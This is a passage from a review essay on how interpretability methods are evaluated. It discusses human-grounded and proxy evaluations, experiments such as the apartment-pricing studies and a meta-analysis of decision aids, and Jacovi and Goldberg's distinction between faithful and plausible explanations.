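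The team then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating of a defective classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether a method can expose an unknown shortcut, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some post-hoc methods may be able to.

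Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when an explanation looks wrong, either the model or the explanation method could be at fault, and a person can't tell which by looking at it. An explanation that looks right may also misrepresent a flawed model. Kim and Doshi-Velez acknowledge, for example, that many methods for making saliency maps produced similar maps for trained and random networks, and that researchers overlooked this partly because the maps showed "what we expected to see".

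On this evidence, post-hoc explanations are better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. But the argument from incompleteness depends on explanations revealing gaps that nobody suspected, since people can write tests for the gaps they already suspect. Models that people can read directly may do better. A doctor who reads through the pneumonia model described earlier will come across the asthma term even if she isn't looking for it. Adebayo and colleagues tested only post-hoc methods, and only on image networks.

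### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, from the most expensive and specific to the cheapest and most general.

An application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people and the work it is meant for. To evaluate a diagnostic system, a researcher measures whether doctors make fewer errors when they diagnose patients with its help. For a system that gives homework hints, she measures the students' later test results. Experts may also do a shorter or partial version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with human-written ones, which are a harder standard to beat than no explanation.

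A human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but simplifies the task, so the researcher can recruit laypeople. She then has to score explanations without relying on the original task's goal, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three ways to do this.

In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the one they find better, so the test measures only what people like. In tests with *HIVE* (2021), a framework for evaluating visual explanations, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

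In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input x and has to work out the model's output, so the correct answer is f(x). The lender's points card from the previous section gives 2 points each for a delinquency and recent inquiries and 1 each for a short history and high utilization, with denial at 4. An applicant with a delinquency, a short history and high utilization has 4 points, so the correct answer is "denied", even if this applicant would have repaid the loan.

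In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what would have to change to get a different one. For this applicant, removing any one of the three marks would change the output. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) use an easier variant in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They specify a change Δ to one feature and ask whether it will lower the output, that is, whether f(x + Δ) < f(x).

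An explanation can be good for one of these tasks and poor for the other. "Without the delinquency you would have been approved" answers the counterfactual question for one applicant but does little to help predict the decision for the next applicant.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also count an older experiment, the intrusion test, as a form of forward simulation. It applies to topic models, which sort the words of a document collection into groups that tend to occur together. The researcher takes a group such as "loan, bank, interest, mortgage, deposit", adds "goalkeeper", and asks people to find the intruder. If they can, the group makes sense to them. They may succeed just by knowing English, though, so the test shows that the model's output is coherent but gives little evidence of whether anyone could predict it.

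A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses a proxy measure, such as the number of features a model uses, and shows that her method scores better on it. Alternatively, she improves the accuracy of a type of model that others have shown to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level suitable when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

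### What a proxy measure depends on

On Doshi-Velez and Kim's account, proxy measures count only if experiments with people have validated them. For example, a model with five features is more interpretable than one with nine only if people understand it better. Simplified tasks also need evidence that success at them goes with success at real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed both links as open problems, and meanwhile asked researchers to match their evaluation to their claim, so that researchers who claim to help doctors should run their tests with doctors.

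Researchers have since produced proxies much faster than they have validated them. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on evaluation without people and sorted their measures into 41 groups, but the field has not agreed on which to use. According to a survey that Nofshin and colleagues cite, only about 20% of such work includes a check with real users. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* finds human evaluation less common in mechanistic interpretability than in neighboring fields, partly because it is hard and expensive to label what a component does when it responds to several unrelated things.

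The link from simplified to real tasks also looks weak. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that simulation tests predict success at real tasks poorly. This may be because forward simulation gives full marks for reproducing the model's mistakes, while a loan officer who works with a model needs to know when to overrule it.

Some later authors have changed the meaning of functionally-grounded evaluation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, keep the names of the three levels but describe this one as checking how well an explanation reflects the model, which is faithfulness. The number of features is a typical measure under the original meaning, because it serves as a proxy for people's understanding, but it hardly fits the new one. The change also means that experiments with people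 can no longer validate the measures used at this level. Such experiments can show whether short explanations are easier to understand, but people who can't see inside a network can't confirm that an explanation matches it.

### A table of tasks and methods

To find out which proxies suit which tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table. Each row would be a real task, each column a method of explanation, and each cell the measured performance of people doing that task with that method. Here is a small invented version, in which each number is the gain in accuracy over having no explanation, in percentage points:

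| Task | One-sentence reason | Full list of attributions | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks a lender's model for use of gender | 9 | 21 | 12 |
| Doctor decides at the bedside | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderator judges a social media post | 17 | 8 | ? |

Two hidden factors, detail and brevity, could produce these numbers. They would do so if the sentence scored 1 for detail and 4 for brevity, the full list 4 and 1, and the past cases 2 and 2. If the auditor's task has a weight of 5 on detail and 1 on brevity, the sentence scores 5 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 9 for her and the full list scores 5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 21. The doctor's weights are the reverse, 1 on detail and 5 on brevity. The moderator's two known results fit weights of 1 and 4, which predict 1 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 for the missing cell. Online shops use the same technique to guess what a customer will like from a few purchases.

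In a real table, a computer would find the factors from the numbers alone, and researchers would have to guess what the factors meant and test their guesses. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested some possible factors in advance. Tasks might differ in whether the user needs to understand one decision or the model's general patterns, what the problem leaves out and how serious the omission is, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. Methods might differ in their "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, which could be raw features, broader concepts such as "neurological disorder", or whole examples. They might also differ in the number of chunks, how the chunks combine, and whether the explanation conveys uncertainty.

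Nobody appears to have built the full table. Nofshin and colleagues, who include Doshi-Velez, say that testing every combination of explanation and task is impractical. They replaced the columns with properties of explanations, such as sparsity and robustness (how little an explanation changes between similar inputs), and the rows with three simplified tasks: forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and detecting whether a model used a forbidden feature. To reduce the number of experiments, they first ran the tasks with small decision trees as simulated users and got 17 predictions that one property would help more than another. Seven of these held up when tested with 156 people. Thirteen held up among the better-performing half of participants, but each group had only about ten people before that split. The ten predictions that failed in the full sample fit a warning from Madsen and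 colleagues that simulated users give over-optimistic results.

Nofshin and colleagues also report that, of two earlier studies of counterfactual simulation, one found that LIME was the best method and the other favored explanation by typical examples. This is a problem for the original design, because a cell has no single value if the same task and method can give different results in different studies.

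Others have proposed alternatives to filling the table with performance measurements. Liao and colleagues asked experts and crowd workers which qualities of an explanation matter most in different situations, so their table contains opinions. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) proposes asking users what kind of explanation they need and designing the method to fit, instead of inferring the hidden factors from results. A chemist, for example, could ask for an explanation in terms of the parts of a molecule. This avoids the work of filling in the table, but it assumes that users know what will help them.

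### Clear but false explanations

Suppose the lender's model denies an applicant because of her postal code, but the notice gives a missed payment as the reason. The notice is in terms she understands, so the wording of the definition does not clearly exclude it.

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) raised a version of this objection to Doshi-Velez and Kim within months of their paper. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People tend to trust and understand what matches their expectations. If those expectations are mistaken, an explanation can score higher for matching them when the evaluation relies on people's judgment. The table could inherit this bias because researchers publish and imitate the methods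 that score well. Over time, the columns would fill with explanations that suit people's preferences, and the hidden factors would reflect those preferences.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition does not require a true account. Even if "explain" implies truth, since a storm that never happened cannot explain a bridge's collapse, the definition also allows people to present a model instead of explaining it, and a lender can present almost anything. Doshi-Velez and Kim could better defend the definition by pointing to their tests, which can expose a false account. In forward simulation, people's predictions are checked against the model's actual output, so a false account that leads them to wrong predictions fails. In a real audit for discrimination, the false notice would lead the auditor to clear a model that she should have stopped. Kim and Doshi-Velez later asked for this kind of evidence,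 from studies of which features of post-hoc explanations help people find real faults.

This reply works only if the researcher knows the right verdict. Adebayo and colleagues knew it because they had planted the defects themselves. When a model is already in use, nobody knows what the auditor should find, which is why she wants an explanation.

Herman suggests building explanations in two stages. A researcher first fits the most faithful explanation of a given form, such as a decision tree 40 questions deep, and then cuts it to 10 so that people can follow it. She can then measure how much accuracy is lost, instead of letting users' preferences decide the trade-off unnoticed. But the measure Herman proposes compares only the tree's outputs with the model's, and forward simulation also checks only outputs. If the applicants from certain postal codes in the lender's test data are exactly the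 ones who have missed a payment, the false notice gets a perfect score on both tests.

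## What experiments with people measure and what they found

Experiments with people can show that a model is "interpretable" in several senses. People may predict its output correctly, like or trust the explanation, or make better decisions with it. Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another, which is safe only if the two are correlated.

The evidence comes from a small part of the field. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. User studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues,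 2025) reviews 100 articles on that topic alone. There are now enough experiments to pool their results.

### Explanations add little to the advice itself

One recent synthesis concerns decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people classified cases and could be right or wrong. Haag expressed each result as a standardized mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

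SMD = (average with explanations − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

People who received an AI's predictions with explanations outperformed people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who received predictions without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations, in comparisons with 7,706 participants, so most of the benefit comes from the prediction. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the first difference is about five more correct answers in 100 and the second is about one.

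Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poorly documented random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies, while in the low-risk studies it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but chance could easily produce differences of this size.

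An experiment that compares explained advice only with no advice will misattribute gains from the prediction to the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this by revealing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision.

Explanations have little room to improve people's decisions when the model is already right most of the time. Suppose a loan officer always follows a model that is right about 80 of 100 applicants, so she also gets 80 right. An explanation can raise her score only by helping her recognize some of the model's 20 mistakes. If it leads her to overrule the model ten times, and the model was wrong in five of those cases, she gains five correct decisions and loses five, so her score stays at 80.

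Explanations can also make people less willing to overrule an AI. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and varied whether they saw which features had influenced its advice. They focused on how often people gave up a correct first judgment for wrong advice. Explanations directly reduced these switches, but they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to assign it more of the responsibility, both of which were associated with more switches to wrong answers. They found no comparable effects when the advice was correct. Because they manipulated only the explanations, the evidence that trust and responsibility caused the extra errors is weaker than the evidence that explanations increased trust and shifted responsibility to the AI.

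iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on a study of people screening real submissions to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve. The study found that the AI's recommendations improved evaluators' decisions when given without explanations. With a narrative explanation, evaluators followed the advice more often but did not decide better. A researcher who measured only how often people accepted the advice would have preferred the version with explanations.

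### Satisfaction, clarity and confidence

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is much easier than testing whether it did. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared the two methods by giving some people explanations that contained no information.

In one experiment, 189 people recruited online chose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the public pension, to get the most from it. Participants practiced on ten scenarios, saw the right answers, and then took a test with ten more. During practice, one group of 63 got no explanations. Another got useful ones, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. A third got "placebic" explanations, which only restated that the best age was the one that paid the most.

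On the test, people who had received useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group with none. The difference between useful and placebic explanations was statistically significant. The difference between useful explanations and none was just short of significance, though the group with useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. Yet the two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent, differing by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

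People who felt that the practice had prepared them well did tend to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error. But they gave these ratings after a test that had shown them their error on every scenario, so they may have been reporting how well they had done. Shymanski and colleagues found that the ratings were more closely related to people's performance than to the kind of explanation they had received.

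Their participants were laypeople in an unfamiliar subject, and professionals might judge explanations better. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers decided whether each case was a risk after seeing a model's risk score, either alone or with an explanation from one of eight versions of the attribution method SHAP. Everything else on the screen stayed the same. The versions differ in what they substitute for a feature when calculating the model's output without it.

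None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The three that raised confidence most multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 60%. The versions also differed in how clear people found them, and the clearest was not among these three, so which method comes out best can depend even on which subjective rating is used.

The accuracy estimates are imprecise because the experiment had 37 reviewers. With the version that people found clearest, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, with a standard error of 0.23, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm. But the result agrees with Haag's average, which is based on far more people.

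Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether common proxy measures predict how people respond to explanations. None of the proxies was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Sparsity, which researchers often assume makes an explanation easier to understand, was associated with lower confidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for experiments to validate proxies, and these proxies failed, at least as predictors of what people say about attributions on tabular data.

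Many experiments also measure trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main factor. Matschak and colleagues' results show that more trust is not always an improvement.

### Running a model by hand

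Earlier experiments tested whether people can work out what a model will do, which is the sense of "interpretable" closest to Lipton's. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people recruited online a decision tree, a logistic regression or a small neural network. They asked people what the model would answer for a given input, and what it would answer if one number in that input changed.

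The tree was a flow chart. For the other two models, people filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add, with one page for each layer of the network. For the "what if" question, they could see their completed worksheet but got no blank one for a second calculation, so they had to judge how the change would affect the result. The data were artificial, so no one could rely on knowledge of the subject. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50%.

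The results supported the common view that trees and logistic regressions are easier to follow than neural networks. People could simulate the networks with the worksheet but failed the "what if" questions about them. Apparently, people can follow instructions to the right output without learning how the output depends on the input. The auditor who recomputes a score by hand may therefore be unable to tell an applicant what would happen if she paid off one card.

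Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performs on an input. A path five questions deep through one of their example trees took 17 operations, and a path ten questions deep took 32. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes across the two tasks. This makes the number of operations one of the few proxy measures with experimental support, though only for these two tasks. The result also supports the earlier comparison of a small network with a linear model of 10,000 features, in which the number of multiplications decided which was more simulatable.

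Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, with 150 people each, on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. According to Slack and colleagues' summary, more complex rules slowed people down but had no significant effect on accuracy. Adding new intermediate concepts to the rules slowed people more than repeating conditions did. People with no time limit may compensate for complexity by working more slowly. A doctor at the bedside often can't, so the same results could favor a complex rule set for an auditor but count against it for the doctor.

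When people predict a model's output from an explanation, the explanation can reveal the output. For example, anyone can predict a denial from a notice that begins "You were denied because" without understanding anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent this. They measured how well people predicted a model's outputs, showed them examples with explanations, and then tested them on new inputs without explanations, so any improvement had to come from what people had learned about the model.

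Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods under these conditions. LIME clearly improved people's predictions for tables of data, and a method based on typical examples helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. Most other combinations of method and task showed no clear benefit. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

These experiments don't show whether people who predict a model well also decide well with its help. Buçinca and colleagues studied this in 2020 by having some people predict an AI's nutrition recommendations and others make the nutrition decisions themselves. Shymanski and colleagues summarize the conclusion that neither subjective ratings nor tests of how well people understand the model are good predictors of how well people and an AI perform together.

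### Apartment prices and the extra bathrooms

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

In the first experiment, researchers randomly split 1,250 people into five groups. Two groups had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two had a model with eight features. In each pair, only one group saw the model's weights. The fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so differences between the groups with a model came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what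 it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Showing the weights therefore made a model easier to simulate only when it had two features.

Being able to simulate the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. On average, the groups with a model made smaller errors than the group without one, but larger errors than the model itself.

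The researchers then tested whether people would notice a serious mistake. They invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars to the predicted price. People who could see the weights corrected this inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

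Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two reasons why seeing the weights made the mistake harder to catch. A display full of numbers may distract people from the odd layout. People may also anchor on the guess they have just made about the model's prediction. Those who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. Anchoring on this wrong guess may have kept their own price estimates down, which would partly explain why those estimates were more accurate.

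The later experiments fit this explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there would be a model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. This experiment also measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. Again, the group with the visible two-feature model did not differ significantly on this measure from the group with the hidden eight-feature model.

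In the fourth experiment, 800 people priced apartments with the two-feature model, and half of them saw a message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who didn't, but visible weights made no significant difference when the message was shown. The message also helped people overall, whether or not they could see the weights.

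### What a defender of simulation tests can reply

In these experiments, being able to simulate the model did not mean that users would notice its mistakes. Transparency made mistakes harder to notice, but either a one-line warning or having users make their own estimate first removed this effect. The experiments covered only one kind of model, one task and laypeople, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge.

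A defender can answer that simulation was never meant to be a proxy for good decisions. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defense attorney whose client has received a high risk score from a model. Her actual tasks may be to check that the score is correct, which requires simulating the model, and to argue about how much it would change if one fact were different, which is a "what if" question. Haag left studies of this kind out of the meta-analysis to keep the remaining ones comparable, so the small average effect on decisions is not evidence against them. Slack and colleagues also treat their tests as a minimum. If people fail them, nobody should call the model interpretable in this sense, but passing does not establish every other benefit.

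The two kinds of success are also related in a way that shows when one can stand in for the other. Let a be the actual price, m the model's prediction and u a person's guess at that prediction, and suppose she gives the same guess as her estimate of the price. Then

|a − u| ≤ |a − m| + |m − u|.

Her error is at most the model's error plus her simulation error. If the model is always right, simulating it well is the same as deciding well. The Social Security experiment was close to this case, because Shymanski and colleagues took the correct filing ages from an online calculator and wrote the useful explanations to reflect how it works. People who learned to predict the calculator also learned to choose the right ages. If the model is wrong, someone who simulates it perfectly makes the same error. Simulation tests are therefore a reasonable substitute for decision tests when the model is reliable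 and people have to learn from it, but a poor one when people are there to catch its mistakes.

Most experiments on decisions do not test whether people learn from explanations in ways that help with later decisions. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task, to prepare people for the next one, because they were too different from the rest. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations may help people learn which features of a case matter and how to use them. If so, the benefit could appear in later decisions, which a study of a single session with the AI would not measure.

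The best argument for transparent models comes from the design of the apartment experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that the model would price badly, and they found them by looking at its weights. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, they could predict where it would fail, much as a doctor who read the pneumonia model could from its asthma term. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for faults before anyone used the model, while their participants were pricing one apartment after another.

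## Jacovi and Goldberg's separation of faithful from convincing explanations

In the apartment experiments, people who saw the linear model's weights had an exact description of how it set prices, but the description did not help them catch the model's worst mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg worried more about the reverse case, in which an explanation misdescribes the model but people find it convincing and act on it.

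Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reached its output. It depends only on the explanation and the model, so readers' opinions can't make an explanation more faithful. Plausibility is how well the explanation convinces readers, so a researcher can measure it without access to the model.

### Each without the other

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human explanations, like the game commentator that Lipton discussed. Its explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful, because training rewards the generator for sounding like a person and never compares its text with the model's computation. A generator trained on loan officers' reasons could therefore write the false notice from the earlier example, which blamed a missed payment for a denial based on postal code.

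Faithful explanations can also fail to convince. The defective X-ray networks described earlier relied on a hospital tag, and a doctor told that a child's bones looked immature "because of the tag" might reject this true account as absurd. In other cases the account is too detailed to follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers already have a complete causal account of any neural network in terms of its weights and activations. This account is perfectly accurate but gives people no understanding of the principles behind the network's behavior.

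Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions, but the model relied mainly on the defendant's age. Such an explanation can do more harm the more convincing it is, because a convinced judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning instead of setting it aside as odd, and the defense may spend its time disputing the convictions.

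### A heat map of random words

Jacovi and Goldberg invented an extreme case to show that testing whether explanations help people doesn't establish whether they describe the model accurately. A model classifies texts, and a heat map colors the words that supposedly affected its answer. The map colors random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find a map of punctuation unconvincing and distrust the answer that comes with it, so they do better with the map than without it, even though the map is accurate about the model only by luck.

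Suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts its answer when she sees colored words and reverses it when she sees colored commas gets all 100 right. The map would help even if it were less reliable. If it colored content words for 72 of the 80 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, and commas for the rest, she would accept 72 right answers and reverse 14 wrong ones, for a score of 86.

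Jacovi and Goldberg go too far when they add that any degree of correlation between plausibility and the model's correctness will improve users' performance. Suppose the map colored punctuation for 8 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Colored punctuation would still be a sign of error, since it would accompany 20% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones. But the same user would reverse all twelve answers, correcting four and spoiling eight, and end up with 76 right instead of 80. A weak signal helps only people who react to it cautiously, for example by taking a second look.

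The thought experiment shows that better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness when the user only has to accept or reject an answer. Other tasks are harder to do with a false explanation. If a researcher asked the same users to predict the model's answer with the colored words deleted, the random map would not help them, because the right prediction depends on what the model does with those words. Success at a task is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the task requires true information about the model.

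### Five guidelines for testing faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg gave five guidelines. One, based on the lesson of the heat map, is that tests of faithfulness should not rely on how well users perform with a system.

Researchers should state whether they are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility, and choose a method that suits it. Many papers do neither, so people unfamiliar with the technology may mistake evidence that an explanation is convincing for evidence that it is true. Researchers should also test supposedly interpretable models as strictly as post-hoc explanations, even when the interpretability is said to come from the model's design.

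The two remaining guidelines keep people's opinions out of the evaluation of faithfulness. Researchers should not ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone able to judge that would not need the explanation. They also should not score explanations against reasons that people have written or marked. Those reasons reflect what people think the model should have done, but an explanation has to be accurate about the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

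Movie reviews show how such labels can mislead. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite evidence that when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", classifiers trained on reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of the text. A person asked why the review is negative might mark "dull" and "predictable". A faithful highlight would mark the rating, so it would get no credit when a researcher compared it with the person's marks.

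### Can people judge a model whose mechanism they know?

The argument against human judgment assumes that nobody knows how the model works, but researchers can arrange to know at least part of it. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three collections of texts, two of movie reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, they inserted one of two made-up words into copies of some texts and labeled each copy according to the word. In the hardest, they inserted both words and labeled each copy according to which came first.

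They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts where only the inserted words could reveal the label, models trained with the shortcuts were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original texts did no better than guessing, at 50%. The inserted words therefore had to matter most to the models trained with the shortcuts, so a faithful attribution method should rank those words at the top.

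How well a method found the planted words depended on the model. One method multiplies each word's internal representation by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that representation. When there was a single planted word, this method always ranked it first for an LSTM, a network that reads text in order. For BERT, a larger transformer network, it did so in only 29% to 59% of texts, depending on the collection. Using only the size of the gradient worked better for BERT, finding at least 99% of the planted words in most of the nine combinations of texts and shortcuts. For the LSTM, it found only about half of them when the shortcut involved two words.

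So Jacovi and Goldberg went too far when they wrote that nobody can obtain correct answers for this problem. Their objection to human-made labels doesn't apply here, because these labels come from an experiment on the model, not from anyone's opinion of the task. They also argued that people who understand a model don't need an explanation, but a method can be tested on a model people understand and then used on one they don't. In the same way, a technician can check a thermometer in ice water, whose temperature she knows, and then use it elsewhere.

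The technician can do this because thermometers work the same way in ice water and in soup. The attribution methods behaved differently even in two networks with the same planted shortcut, so a good result on a known model is weak evidence about an unknown one. The planted words also show only which words the model needed, not how it combined them. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that attributions can't show this either.

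### The assumptions behind existing tests

When a model's mechanisms are unknown, researchers need another way to test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that there was no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, and that different papers tested different properties that researchers thought a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, which they did not endorse.

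| Assumption | Content | What researchers conclude from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models predict alike if and only if they reason in the same way. | A method is unfaithful if it explains two models with the same decisions differently. An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to other decisions than the model's. |
| Prediction | For similar inputs, a model's decisions are similar exactly when its reasoning is. | A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. |
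| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. | Heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. |

Two sorting programs are enough to refute the model assumption. Given 3, 1, 2, one program compares neighbors and swaps any that are in the wrong order, which produces 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. The other finds the smallest number in the whole list, puts it first, and repeats this with the rest. Both programs produce the same output for every list. A method that describes each program correctly must describe them differently, but under the model assumption it would count as unfaithful for doing so.

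Half of the assumption is correct, however. Two programs that follow the same steps do give the same outputs, so an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's can't fully describe the model's process. Researchers can therefore use fidelity to refute an explanation but not to confirm one, as the two sorting programs show.

Trained networks can differ in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, where 50 + 20 = 11. The networks usually placed the numbers around a circle. Some then added the two angles, as one does when reading a clock. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers and determined which slice of the circle it fell in, as if the circle were a pizza. If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the center, where all the slices meet,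 so the pizza method produces a weaker score for the right answer. This makes it possible to tell the methods apart:

clock score for answer c = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score for answer c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers being added, and w sets their spacing around the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

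These networks are a less strict counterexample than the sorting programs, because they can give the same answer with different scores, and someone who counts the scores as part of the prediction can say that the networks predict differently. It is also disputed whether they reason differently. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out the same abstract algorithm. In both, groups of neurons narrow the answer down to different sets of candidates, and the right answer is the one the sets have in common. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways of implementing the algorithm.

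Both descriptions can be right, because "the same reasoning process" depends on how much detail one includes. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, a program that sorts a list by swapping neighboring items. They first leave out the individual comparisons and keep only the list after each pass. Then they merge the passes until only the unsorted input and the sorted output remain. At that level of detail, every correct sorting program has the same reasoning process and the model assumption is true, but the explanation no longer describes how bubble sort works.

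Some researchers nevertheless treat the assumption as a requirement. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires implementation invariance, meaning that attributions must be identical for any two networks with the same outputs on all inputs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists this property among the standard axioms. Geiger and colleagues criticize LIME for the same property, since it gives models with the same behavior the same explanation by design. The two positions suit different questions. An applicant who asks which facts affected her score has no reason to care how the code is organized, but an engineer may care a great deal. As Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, one of two models with identical behavior may work by sound computation and the other by a brittle shortcut.

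The prediction assumption fails wherever a model changes its method at a boundary. Suppose a lender's decision tree first splits applicants at an income of $50,000. Below that figure it denies anyone with a delinquency, and above it anyone with recent inquiries. Two applicants earn $49,900 and $50,100, and each has both a delinquency and recent inquiries. The tree denies them for different reasons, so an explanation method that reports the true reasons violates the assumption. Similar reasoning can also produce different decisions. If a scorecard denies at 4 points, applicants with 3 and 4 points get different decisions even though the scorecard adds up their points in the same way.

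Researchers use the assumption mostly to disprove faithfulness, because one pair of inputs that violates it is enough, while a proof would need to cover a vast number of pairs. One such test adds a constant to every input and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Small changes are harder to define for text, because words can't be shifted by a small numerical amount.

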